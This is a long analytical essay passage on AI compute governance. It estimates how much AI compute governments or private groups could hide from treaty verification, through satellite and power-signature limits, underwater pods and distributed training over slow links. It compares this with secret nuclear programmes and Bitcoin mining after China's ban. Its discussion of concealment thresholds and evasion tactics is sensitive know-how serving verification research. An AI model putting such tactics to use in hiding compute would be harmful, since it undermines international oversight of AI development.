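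A company with a million chips could assign 100,000 of them to a secret project tomorrow. Few laws forbid that today, so it would count as diversion only under stricter rules, such as a treaty that limited training. The company would already have the buildings, power and engineers, and could attribute the electricity use to its ordinary business. Its weakness would be legal, because prosecutors can demand its records and search its premises, and it has to answer to auditors and shareholders. It could keep the project going for years if its government chose not to investigate, but it would then be a state-tolerated actor, dependent on that government's goodwill.

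### Countries without AI data centres

A government can requisition only the computing power within its reach, and most countries have very little. University of Oxford researchers, whose work the New York Times published in June 2025, found large AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI. In the data Pilz and his colleagues collected, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China had 15%.

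An intelligence agency in one of the other 160 or so countries might find a few dozen AI chips at a university, a bank or a telephone company. If it managed to assemble 100 H100s, running them for a year would provide about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, 3% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The agency could run or adapt a published model, but could not train a large one. To get more compute, it would have to import chips, rent them abroad or hijack them, much as a private group would. Unlike a criminal gang, it would have diplomatic cover and safety from arrest at home, but its country's requisition and secrecy laws would do little to help it obtain compute.

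A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres might get a large amount of compute once by seizing it, and would then find it difficult to replace anything that broke. Malaysia, for example, could send police into an American company's data centre and seize the servers. But the owner could erase its software and data remotely, Nvidia could refuse support, and Washington could stop licensing new chips for the country.

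### What can stop a government

American courts can stop an agency, but slowly. Anthropic waited almost six months for its victory in August. The Washington judges also excused the department for skipping procedures the law requires before a designation, calling this a harmless error. A court acts only if someone sues. A cloud company content with a lucrative classified contract has no reason to sue, and its competitors won't know the contract exists.

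Legislators control money and can let a law expire. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would end bipartisan support for it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their members have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One reason is that American intelligence officials, according to the New York Times, believe the spying allegations against Megaspeed's Alice Huang. But Congress can also help keep a secret, since it funds classified programmes every year and tells only a few members the details. In China, the legislature has never publicly resisted the intelligence services.

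Staff can also refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the US military analyse drone videos, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon lost time and some expertise but continued the project with other companies. A smaller country with only a handful of people who can run a large cluster would find such a refusal much harder to overcome.

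Dependence on foreign chips may be the most serious limit for every country except the United States, and even American companies get most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan. A government can keep a stock of chips hidden for years, but the chips wear out. Meta recorded roughly 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9% of the chips in a year. Technicians can repair many of these faults. If they could repair none and had no spares, a cluster of 100,000 chips would shrink at that rate to about 62,000 in five years. That would still be a lot of compute, but the chips would be outdated. To keep up, the government would have to keep buying, smuggling or making new ones.

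## Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 diverted chips uses as much electricity as a small town, turns nearly all of it into heat, and needs people to build and repair it. Investigators can look for its power use, heat or workers, or they can use sales records to trace the chips. How much compute anyone can run undetected depends mainly on the size of each site and on whether the government that controls the territory helps with the search.

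### Following the chips

Records of who bought AI chips are fairly good because the chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a database from Epoch AI to see how many chips can be traced. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

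Records of who owns AI chips don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold only 15% of the chips, about 3 million, although it had searched only for very large sites. The limit of a million also assumes that the known owners still have their chips and use them as they claim. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the GPUs that Megaspeed, a known buyer, had reportedly imported. A government could also take over chips belonging to its own companies, and the database would still list them under the companies' names. A state's hidden cluster could therefore exceed the limit, whereas a smuggler or criminal group has to get its chips from the untraced part of the market.

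### Looking for cooling equipment

Satellite analysts mostly look for cooling equipment, because it stands beside the building or on its roof. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. They use the count to estimate the site's power draw, then use that to estimate its compute.

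Smaller sites can use more ordinary cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100e give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. At 1,000 H100e, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. The air-conditioning units on a container of 100 H100e resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

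Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Finding every large data centre in the sample also doesn't show how many ordinary factories the program would wrongly flag, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than the public.

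The limit is also in megawatts, and analysts disagree about how many chips a megawatt can run. Koopmanschap and Barten allow one kilowatt per H100. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s implies 1.3 kilowatts each. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that the same number of H100s needs nearer 150 megawatts, of which the chips themselves use about 70. At 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site can run only 6,700 to 7,700 H100s. But newer chips do more work per watt. If a future chip did three times as much work per watt as the H100, a site just below 10 megawatts could hold 20,000 to 30,000 H100e and look no different from the air.

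### Electricity use

A data centre that is training a model draws nearly the same amount of electricity all day, while most offices and shops use much less at night. An electricity company would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts but might not know the cause, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A data centre using 0.1 megawatts can run about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary business customers each use at least that much electricity.

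An operator can keep a data centre out of the electricity company's records by generating power on site. This looks less suspicious than it used to, because politicians now encourage data centres to bring their own supply. But the generators need fuel and give off heat, which may make the site easier to see from the air.

Electricity records are more useful for finding data centres run by private groups than those run by states. A government looking for smugglers or hijackers can order its utilities to hand over the records of every large customer. It can also order those utilities not to disclose a project of its own, in which case foreign investigators have to steal the records or do without them.

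### Inspectors, sensors and informants

Inspectors can settle most doubts about a building if they can enter it, as nuclear inspectors do. They have to test the machines as well as count them, because some may be dummies, like those Supermicro's staff allegedly counted. Several treaty proposals include "challenge inspections", in which one country can demand to see a particular site in another. The country has to suspect a site first, so these inspections work best after satellites or informants have narrowed the search.

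Sensors near a site can pick up noise, vibration from fans and compressors, or electromagnetic signals from the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten think these sensors are most useful for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras. But the operator can dampen the vibration, and someone first has to guess where to put the sensors. Monitoring internet traffic is less promising because chips in one building exchange their results over the building's own network, which the operator can keep off the internet entirely.

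Informants are a separate way to find hidden data centres, since electricians, network engineers, suppliers and researchers all know something about a large project. AI Futures Project also wants to speed up work on reliable lie detectors, which governments could use to question officials and engineers, though it acknowledges that the technology has downsides. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, so a treaty signed soon couldn't depend on them.

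Investigators are more likely to find a hidden data centre if they combine methods that fail for different reasons. If satellites and informants each have an independent 60% chance of finding a site, together they have an 84% chance. The gain is smaller if one measure can defeat both methods. For example, a government could put the site inside a closed military base, where it can explain away the cooling equipment and vet the staff.

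### How large a hidden site could be

The table shows what investigators would be looking for at four sizes of data centre. The last column assumes that each H100e does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and that the whole site works on one training run.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 to 150 MW | many towers or large chillers | the larger cryptocurrency mines | 11 days |
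| 10,000 H100e | 10 to 15 MW | towers or large chillers | smelters, paper mills | 110 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 to 1.5 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, supermarkets | 3 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 to 0.15 MW | ordinary air-conditioning | millions of businesses | 30 years |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them, but their chances fall sharply below that size. If someone does try, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e "cannot be ruled out", although hiding one at the top of the range would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little research exists on deliberate concealment, so this range is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

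Whether these detection limits are good enough depends on what a treaty forbids. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100e could exceed that in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Two other proposals set the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100e about eight years. To exceed that in a reasonable time, a violator would need a site so large that satellites would have a good chance of finding it.

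States have a clear advantage in hiding larger data centres. Building a site for 10,000 H100e would cost around half a billion dollars, which a large smuggling network might be able to raise from its customers. But a private operator would have to hide the site from the local electricity company, planning office, customs service and police. A government hiding its own site controls all of these, so foreigners would have to rely on satellites and spies to find it. A private site of this size would probably last only as long as its host government chose not to look for it. A private group could plausibly hide 100 or even 1,000 H100e from its own government too, so control of territory would give states much less of an advantage at that scale.

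### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide in total. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would first have to find each other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would take joint control of the few companies that design and make AI chips, look for existing chips in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side could audit.

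AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80% interval, that a competent Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and that the United States enforces the plan competently. It counts only diversion that American officials couldn't prove, so they might still strongly suspect it. The 1.5% in Scott Alexander's account is slightly above the top of the interval, which makes it close to the planners' bad case.

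In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median was 1.5 million when the plan came out, but the hidden project in the scenario has only about 500,000.

The median of 1.5 million H100e would be very hard to hide in a few buildings. It would fill 15 sites of 100,000 H100e, each of which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal, or 150 sites of 10,000. If all the chips were H100s, they would need roughly two gigawatts. Even if chips in 2029 did four times as much work per watt, the project would still draw 500 megawatts. One of the planners notes that the 1.5 million figure is "before accounting for detection". The interval also covers only acquiring the chips, so a government might acquire them and still fail to run them unnoticed for the next ten years.

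Some of the assumptions could also make the estimate too low. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already taken about 3% of world compute to China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the interval. Those smugglers faced much weaker checks than Plan A envisages, but chips that entered China without proper records are the ones a government could most easily leave off its declaration. A government that began preparing three years before the agreement instead of one could presumably hide more.

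The planners argue that a hidden project of this size would advance slowly. Their best guess is that AI research with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same ratio held for another factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long, with a range of roughly 12 to 64. This calculation extends an uncertain guess well beyond the case it was made for, but it shows why the planners are not more worried about a hidden 1% of compute.

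A commenter on AI Futures Project's post objected that the amount of compute matters, not the share. He put the power of a human brain at about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, so 1.5 million H100e would equal at least 1.5 million brains. A planner replied that new algorithms spread to secret projects but compute doesn't. The plan therefore lets legal compute grow and restricts new algorithms, which keeps the hidden project's share small. The commenter then asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms itself. Tracking chips can't stop that, so the plan has to rely on the project being slow. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, which makes the comparison weak, but the distinction between share and amount matters. A country that fears falling behind its rival should care mainly about share, while the amount is more important for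 someone worried that a hidden project will build one particular weapon.

Tom Davidson, another critic, points out that Plan A leaves a great deal of compute, which he calls "dry tinder", in legal data centres. If the agreement collapsed, a government could redirect all of it at once. A state with 99% of its chips in declared data centres doesn't need hidden ones if it is willing to expel the inspectors. Others in the online discussion doubt that anyone would attempt a covert project, because governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would not want one, and nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. That seems too optimistic about governments, which may fear AI but still want it before their rivals get it.

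### Data centres under the sea

A state might also try to hide chips underwater, where satellites can't see them and the sea would cool them. Teague and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 H100e would need 75 to 100 steel pods of two megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Supplying the power would be routine, because existing undersea cables carry far more.

Underwater data centres already exist. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a pod off Orkney, in Scotland, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the pod drew only 240 kilowatts and held no GPUs, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander has run commercial pods off Hainan since 2023.

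Maintenance is the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning a fibre connection or unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod without bringing it up. The operator could instead install many spare chips and connections. Teague and colleagues think that only a well-funded state could afford this, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

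Once in place, the pods would be hard to find. In the authors' most extreme case, 200 megawatts of heat enters a current flowing at 0.17 metres per second across a cluster 100 metres wide and mixes through the top 10 metres of water:

temperature rise = 200 million watts ÷ (4 million joules per m³ per °C × 0.17 m/s × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.3°C

Natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C would hide such a change, but in a calm lake the same kind of cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C. A listening device could probably also pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. It would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, and it would have to distinguish the hum from the noise of ships, pumps and wind farms.

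Only states could build a data centre underwater, and the ships building it would be much easier to detect than the finished site. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables, and most broadcast their position. Ships would also have to return for repairs. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a government to prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where lorries can deliver the equipment without attracting attention.

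### When less compute is enough

States have the advantage so far because a dangerous project needs many chips, which require a large building. If a project needed only a few hundred chips, that advantage would shrink. In an older projection, CNAS expected the cost of training a model of a given ability to fall about 1,000-fold within five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed, and better chips provide more computing per dollar. Both also make a project easier to hide, because the same work fits in a smaller building.

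If power needs fell as fast as cost, a training run that now needs a 100-megawatt site would need 100 kilowatts five years later, about as much as a container of H100s uses. Power needs will probably fall more slowly, because part of the cost saving comes from lower chip prices rather than better efficiency. Even a hundredfold drop would reduce the site to one megawatt, and its chillers would then look like a supermarket's.

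Sales records would have to be nearly perfect to catch projects that small. Suppose investigators accounted for 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips. The missing 20,000 would be a minor problem if one government had them all, because it could run only one or two medium-sized sites. But they could also supply 200 private groups with 100 chips each, and police would have to find every group. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do. Tracking new chips from the factory doesn't depend on the size of a site. If it works, investigators need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach such sites afterwards.

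Smaller needs would not necessarily put private groups ahead. Advanced models become cheap only after several years, and by then governments and large companies have better ones. A criminal group might be content with an older model if it could do what the group wanted. But a hidden project that has to compete with the most advanced developers gains nothing from falling costs, because its competitors' costs fall too.

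Ordinary gaming computers don't offer an easy way round the rules either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that delays and limited memory make a collection of small chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests. An H100 costs about $40,000, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if cheap graphics cards did the same job. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider consumer chips, so they leave open how much training someone could do with a very large number of them.

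### Training on many small sites

An evader who needs thousands of chips might put a few in each of many places to avoid using large buildings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this case under deliberately difficult conditions. Each site has at most 16 H100e and a household internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links between servers in a data centre. The authorities also search for the network by monitoring internet traffic, electricity, water use and heat, and by inspecting suspicious buildings.

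Such a connection would be far too slow for ordinary training methods. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so sending a complete set of updates would take 18 hours after every training step. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then share a summary of the changes. The sites training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shared updates only every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, which a site could send over the slow connection in less than three minutes.

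Covenant-72B shows that training over slow links can work at a modest scale. Its developers combined about 20 copies of the model, whereas a secret project at the frontier might have to combine thousands. Nobody has publicly shown that the method still works well with that many. The resulting model is also reportedly only about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

Memory is another problem for the evader. Common training methods need around 16 bytes per model parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6,500 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so several sites of that size would have to split each copy of the model and exchange results over the internet, which slows training.

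MIRI's proposed memory limit would make older chips with a lot of memory for their speed less useful to an evader. About 50 A100s equal 16 H100e, and 50 of the 80-gigabyte version have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The limit would allow an unregistered site at most 1,280 gigabytes, or 16 of these A100s, so the evader would need many more sites.

Satellites and electricity records would do little to reveal sites this small. Sixteen H100s use 20 to 25 kilowatts, well below the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre looks like any other business. MIRI's researcher relies more on tracking existing chips when the treaty begins, so that few remain for an evader to collect, and on inspections that might connect one site to the rest. He concedes that an evader could obscure those connections with misleading traffic and VPNs, which hide where internet traffic comes from and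 goes to.

The number of sites may be the evader's greatest weakness. If a network has 20,000 sites and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that all of them stay hidden that year is only about 14%. If the risk per site were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 82%. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily reveal the others, especially if the technicians knew only their own. A government could improve its odds by putting sites in embassies, barracks and public offices, and by paying staff who already have security clearances. A private group would have to rent thousands of rooms and trust thousands of people. It could avoid most of the expense by asking volunteers to contribute chips they already own, but people looking for the network could volunteer too.

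## How long earlier secret programmes and illicit networks lasted

Any figure for how often secret computing sites are exposed is a guess, because nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden AI project that ran for years. Older secrets offer some guidance. Governments have hidden weapons programmes that needed large buildings and thousands of staff, and private groups have secretly sold nuclear equipment and made nerve gas. In the table, a secret counts as exposed once outsiders confronted the people responsible or made it public. Most starting dates are approximate.

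| Case | Began | Exposed | Years | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | inspections after a lost war, and a defector |
| Iran's uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | an exile group that named the Natanz site |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | photographs from inside the building |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1990 | 17 | a defector |
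| Secret ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | leaked agency histories |
| A. Q. Khan's nuclear exports | 1987 | 2003 | 16 | informants and a seized cargo |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | 1990 | 1995 | 5 | its own crimes |

### State programmes

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began to enrich uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that a bomb needs. Iraq relied mainly on a method that the United States had given up after the 1940s, so exporters weren't watching for the parts. International inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year, but they saw only what Iraq had declared, and secret work went on in other buildings there. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty.

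Iraq's defeat gave those inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector told them about the enrichment machines, and in June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Without the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for several more years. After nine years and billions of dollars, it had produced only a small amount of enriched uranium, none of it good enough for a bomb.

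Iran's programme began in about 1985 as research on centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries use for enrichment. It stayed small and secret for some 15 years. In about 2000, Iran started building underground halls at Natanz for roughly 50,000 centrifuges. An exile opposition group named the site in August 2002, though American intelligence had probably already noticed it. The research therefore stayed secret far longer than the large construction site, which fits the idea that big data centres are easier to find than small ones. In its defence, Iran said the rules it had accepted didn't require it to declare Natanz until six months before bringing in nuclear material.

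Syria built its reactor near the Euphrates with North Korean help, according to American officials. The builders put a plain outer shell around it and planned to cool it with river water through buried pipes, so there was no cooling tower to show up in satellite images. Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer, and Israel bombed the site in September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that it "very likely" was. Analysts think it would have produced about 25 megawatts of heat, roughly the same as 17,000 to 19,000 H100s with their cooling. The reactor never ran, so Syria never had to hide that heat.

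The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme the following year, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and Americans confronted Moscow the next year. The Soviet government could continue the programme for another decade after an accident that would have shut down most private laboratories, because it controlled the police, the newspapers and the border.

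The longest-lasting secret in the table was a spying operation run through a company, which needed no hidden buildings. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. To read these governments' messages, the agencies had the company sell many of them weakened machines. The Germans withdrew in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Many customers kept buying despite several warnings. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and accused him of spying, and an American newspaper described the suspicions in 1995. Journalists confirmed the story in 2020 after obtaining the agencies' internal histories.

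Crypto AG is more like a classified project in an ordinary commercial data centre than one in a bunker, because the company's location was public knowledge and very few people needed to know who owned it.

Several of these programmes also continued after they were exposed. Iran went on enriching uranium, with interruptions, for more than twenty years after the exiles named Natanz, until Israeli and American air strikes badly damaged its plants in June 2025. Parts of the Soviet programme continued after Pasechnik's defection, and President Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992. Syria lost its reactor at once, but only because another state was willing to bomb it.

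### The Khan network and Aum Shinrikyo

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used European suppliers to equip its bomb programme. From about 1987 he and his partners also sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They used a trading company in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. The factory's managers said they thought the parts were for the oil industry.

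The CIA and British intelligence had informants in A. Q. Khan's network for several years before they acted. In October 2003 they had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December, and the network collapsed within months. Libya had received only part of its order for about 10,000 centrifuges.

Khan's smuggling network lasted sixteen years, but it may not have been private. He confessed on television in February 2004 and said that he had acted without the government's permission. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 Khan took back much of his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Pakistani officials denied this. Soldiers guarded Khan's laboratory, so someone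 senior very likely knew something, but this doesn't prove that anyone gave him orders. He was probably a state-tolerated actor for at least part of the time. If so, the longest-lasting "private" network in the table survived in large part because a government tolerated it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had no such protector, but it had about 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money and some well-trained young scientists. From 1990 it tried and failed to make biological weapons, and then it turned to the nerve gas sarin. In June 1994 its members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, but the police at first suspected a man who lived nearby. Investigators found traces of sarin near one of the group's compounds later that year, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police still hesitated, partly because the law protected religious organisations.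 They were preparing a raid when Aum attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March, killing more than a dozen people. The police searched the group's buildings two days later, and its weapons programme ended.

Aum stayed hidden for five years because the police in Japan, a rich country, were slow to act, rather than because it was especially careful. A private group can last for years under a government that isn't looking for it. But Aum's programme ended within days once the police acted, whereas Iran's continued for decades.

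### Why nuclear rules treat states and thieves separately

Nuclear experts have dealt with this difference since the 1970s by running two systems with different opponents. International safeguards are meant to catch a government that takes material from its own civilian plants for weapons. Physical protection, meaning guards, fences, locks and checks on staff, is meant to stop thieves and terrorists. Each government is responsible for its own guards, who won't report their employer, so safeguards use foreign inspectors. The inspectors check the plant's records against their own measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras.

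The two systems also work at different speeds. Guards have to stop a thief within minutes, before he leaves with the material. Inspectors can't physically stop a government at all, so they try to raise the alarm early enough for other countries to respond. Two definitions make this aim precise:

- A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a first nuclear bomb, allowing for losses along the way. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
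- *Timely detection* means noticing that a significant quantity is missing before the state could turn it into a bomb. The IAEA's traditional goal is about one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment.

Iraq came close to exploiting the gap between inspections. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it planned to take highly enriched fuel from its research reactors, which inspectors knew about, and make a single bomb in about six months. Inspectors came twice a year, so if the Gulf War hadn't stopped the project, Iraq might have finished most of the work before they noticed the fuel was gone.

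Known thieves have taken much less. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian research institute, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took it over several months, in amounts small enough to fall within the institute's expected losses. Police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances who had stolen batteries. The largest known seizures, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were roughly 3 kilograms each, about an eighth of a significant quantity. In 1998 Russian officials reported stopping employees in the Chelyabinsk region who were trying to take 18.5 kilograms, much closer to a significant quantity.

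Even honest operators struggle to detect small losses at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In the 1960s, a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for around 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Some former CIA officials believed that Israel had taken it, while others thought that most of it had gone into pipes, floors and waste. Investigators never established whether the uranium was stolen or lost in processing.

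A treaty on AI would need its own version of both definitions. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100e could reach in three days, so inspectors who came twice a year would arrive far too late. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 H100e would need more than nine months to reach it, and two visits a year might be enough. The strictest limits therefore need something closer to continuous monitoring.

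Dodge and Hochberg object that counting weapons and capping their number doesn't suit AI, because the same model can do civilian or military work with no change in the inventory an inspector sees. They are right that a count of chips can't show what the chips are doing, but it can show that chips are missing, and a government that wants a secret cluster outside the declared sites has to get its chips from somewhere. Dodge and Hochberg also point out that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries to build weapons.

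Iraq's deception led the IAEA to adopt a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. It lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Checking declared sites more carefully would not have found most of Iraq's programme.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

The nuclear cases involve states or unusually determined groups. Cryptocurrency mining in China is a closer match for private computing because ordinary commercial operators run it, using many machines and a lot of electricity. It also seems to have survived a ban by one of the world's most powerful governments.

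Bitcoin miners win new coins by guessing numbers. Analysts measure their computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10^18 guesses per second. They can estimate the network's total from how often somebody wins, but they can't locate the machines that way. To do that, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used records from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings.

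According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 75.53% in September 2019 to practically nothing after the government banned it in June 2021. The whole network slowed by 38% that June, so many Chinese miners did switch off. China's reported share was still about zero in July and August. It returned to 22.29%, or 30.47 EH/s, in September and was 21.11% the following January, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

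The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They think a good number of miners never stopped, and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safer. The figures for Ireland and Germany support this. Together the two countries reportedly had about 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. By January their share had fallen to 5%. But 9% is too little to account for all the mining that reappeared in China. Some miners may have pretended to be in countries with a real mining industry, where nobody would notice them, and others may have switched their machines back on.

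The most recent study, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), estimates that China had 12.2% of the network in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s. This was the third-largest share in the world, five years after the ban. Mining companies surveyed by the Cambridge centre used 7.3 gigawatts for 268 EH/s in mid-2024. At that rate, 115 EH/s takes roughly 3.1 gigawatts, or perhaps 2 if the machines are newer. Either amount would run more than a million H100s.

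These figures are less reliable than they look. The centre's *Methodology* explains that it located miners by their internet addresses, which a proxy server can disguise. False addresses would make China's share look too small. The participating pools covered only 32% to 38% of the network, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China, which could make its share look too large. The centre hasn't updated its map since January 2022, and its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) has no data from China. It cites some reports that mining continues there on a much smaller scale, and others that China may still have a meaningful share of the world total.

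Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and he gives no margin of error. His explanation for the recent decline is also uncertain. *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (Miner Weekly, 2025) reports that Luxor's estimate for China in late 2025 was about 145 EH/s, or 14.05% of the network. The estimate has since fallen by about 21%, to 115 EH/s, while the whole network shrank by roughly 9%. Low Bitcoin prices have forced miners everywhere to switch off old machines, but China's larger drop probably has another cause as well. Philpot suggests police action in Xinjiang. Miner Weekly had heard only anonymous rumours of raids there, and could not confirm how much mining the region had to begin with.

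Even with these doubts, private operators likely kept gigawatts of computing running in China for five years despite the ban, probably by staying small and scattered and using electricity from outside the public grid. Nobody knows how long a typical operator lasted. As in chip smuggling, new operators may have replaced the ones the police shut down. It is also unclear how hard the government tried to enforce the ban. A local official who is glad to sell surplus electricity has little reason to look closely, and miners who rely on him are state-tolerated.

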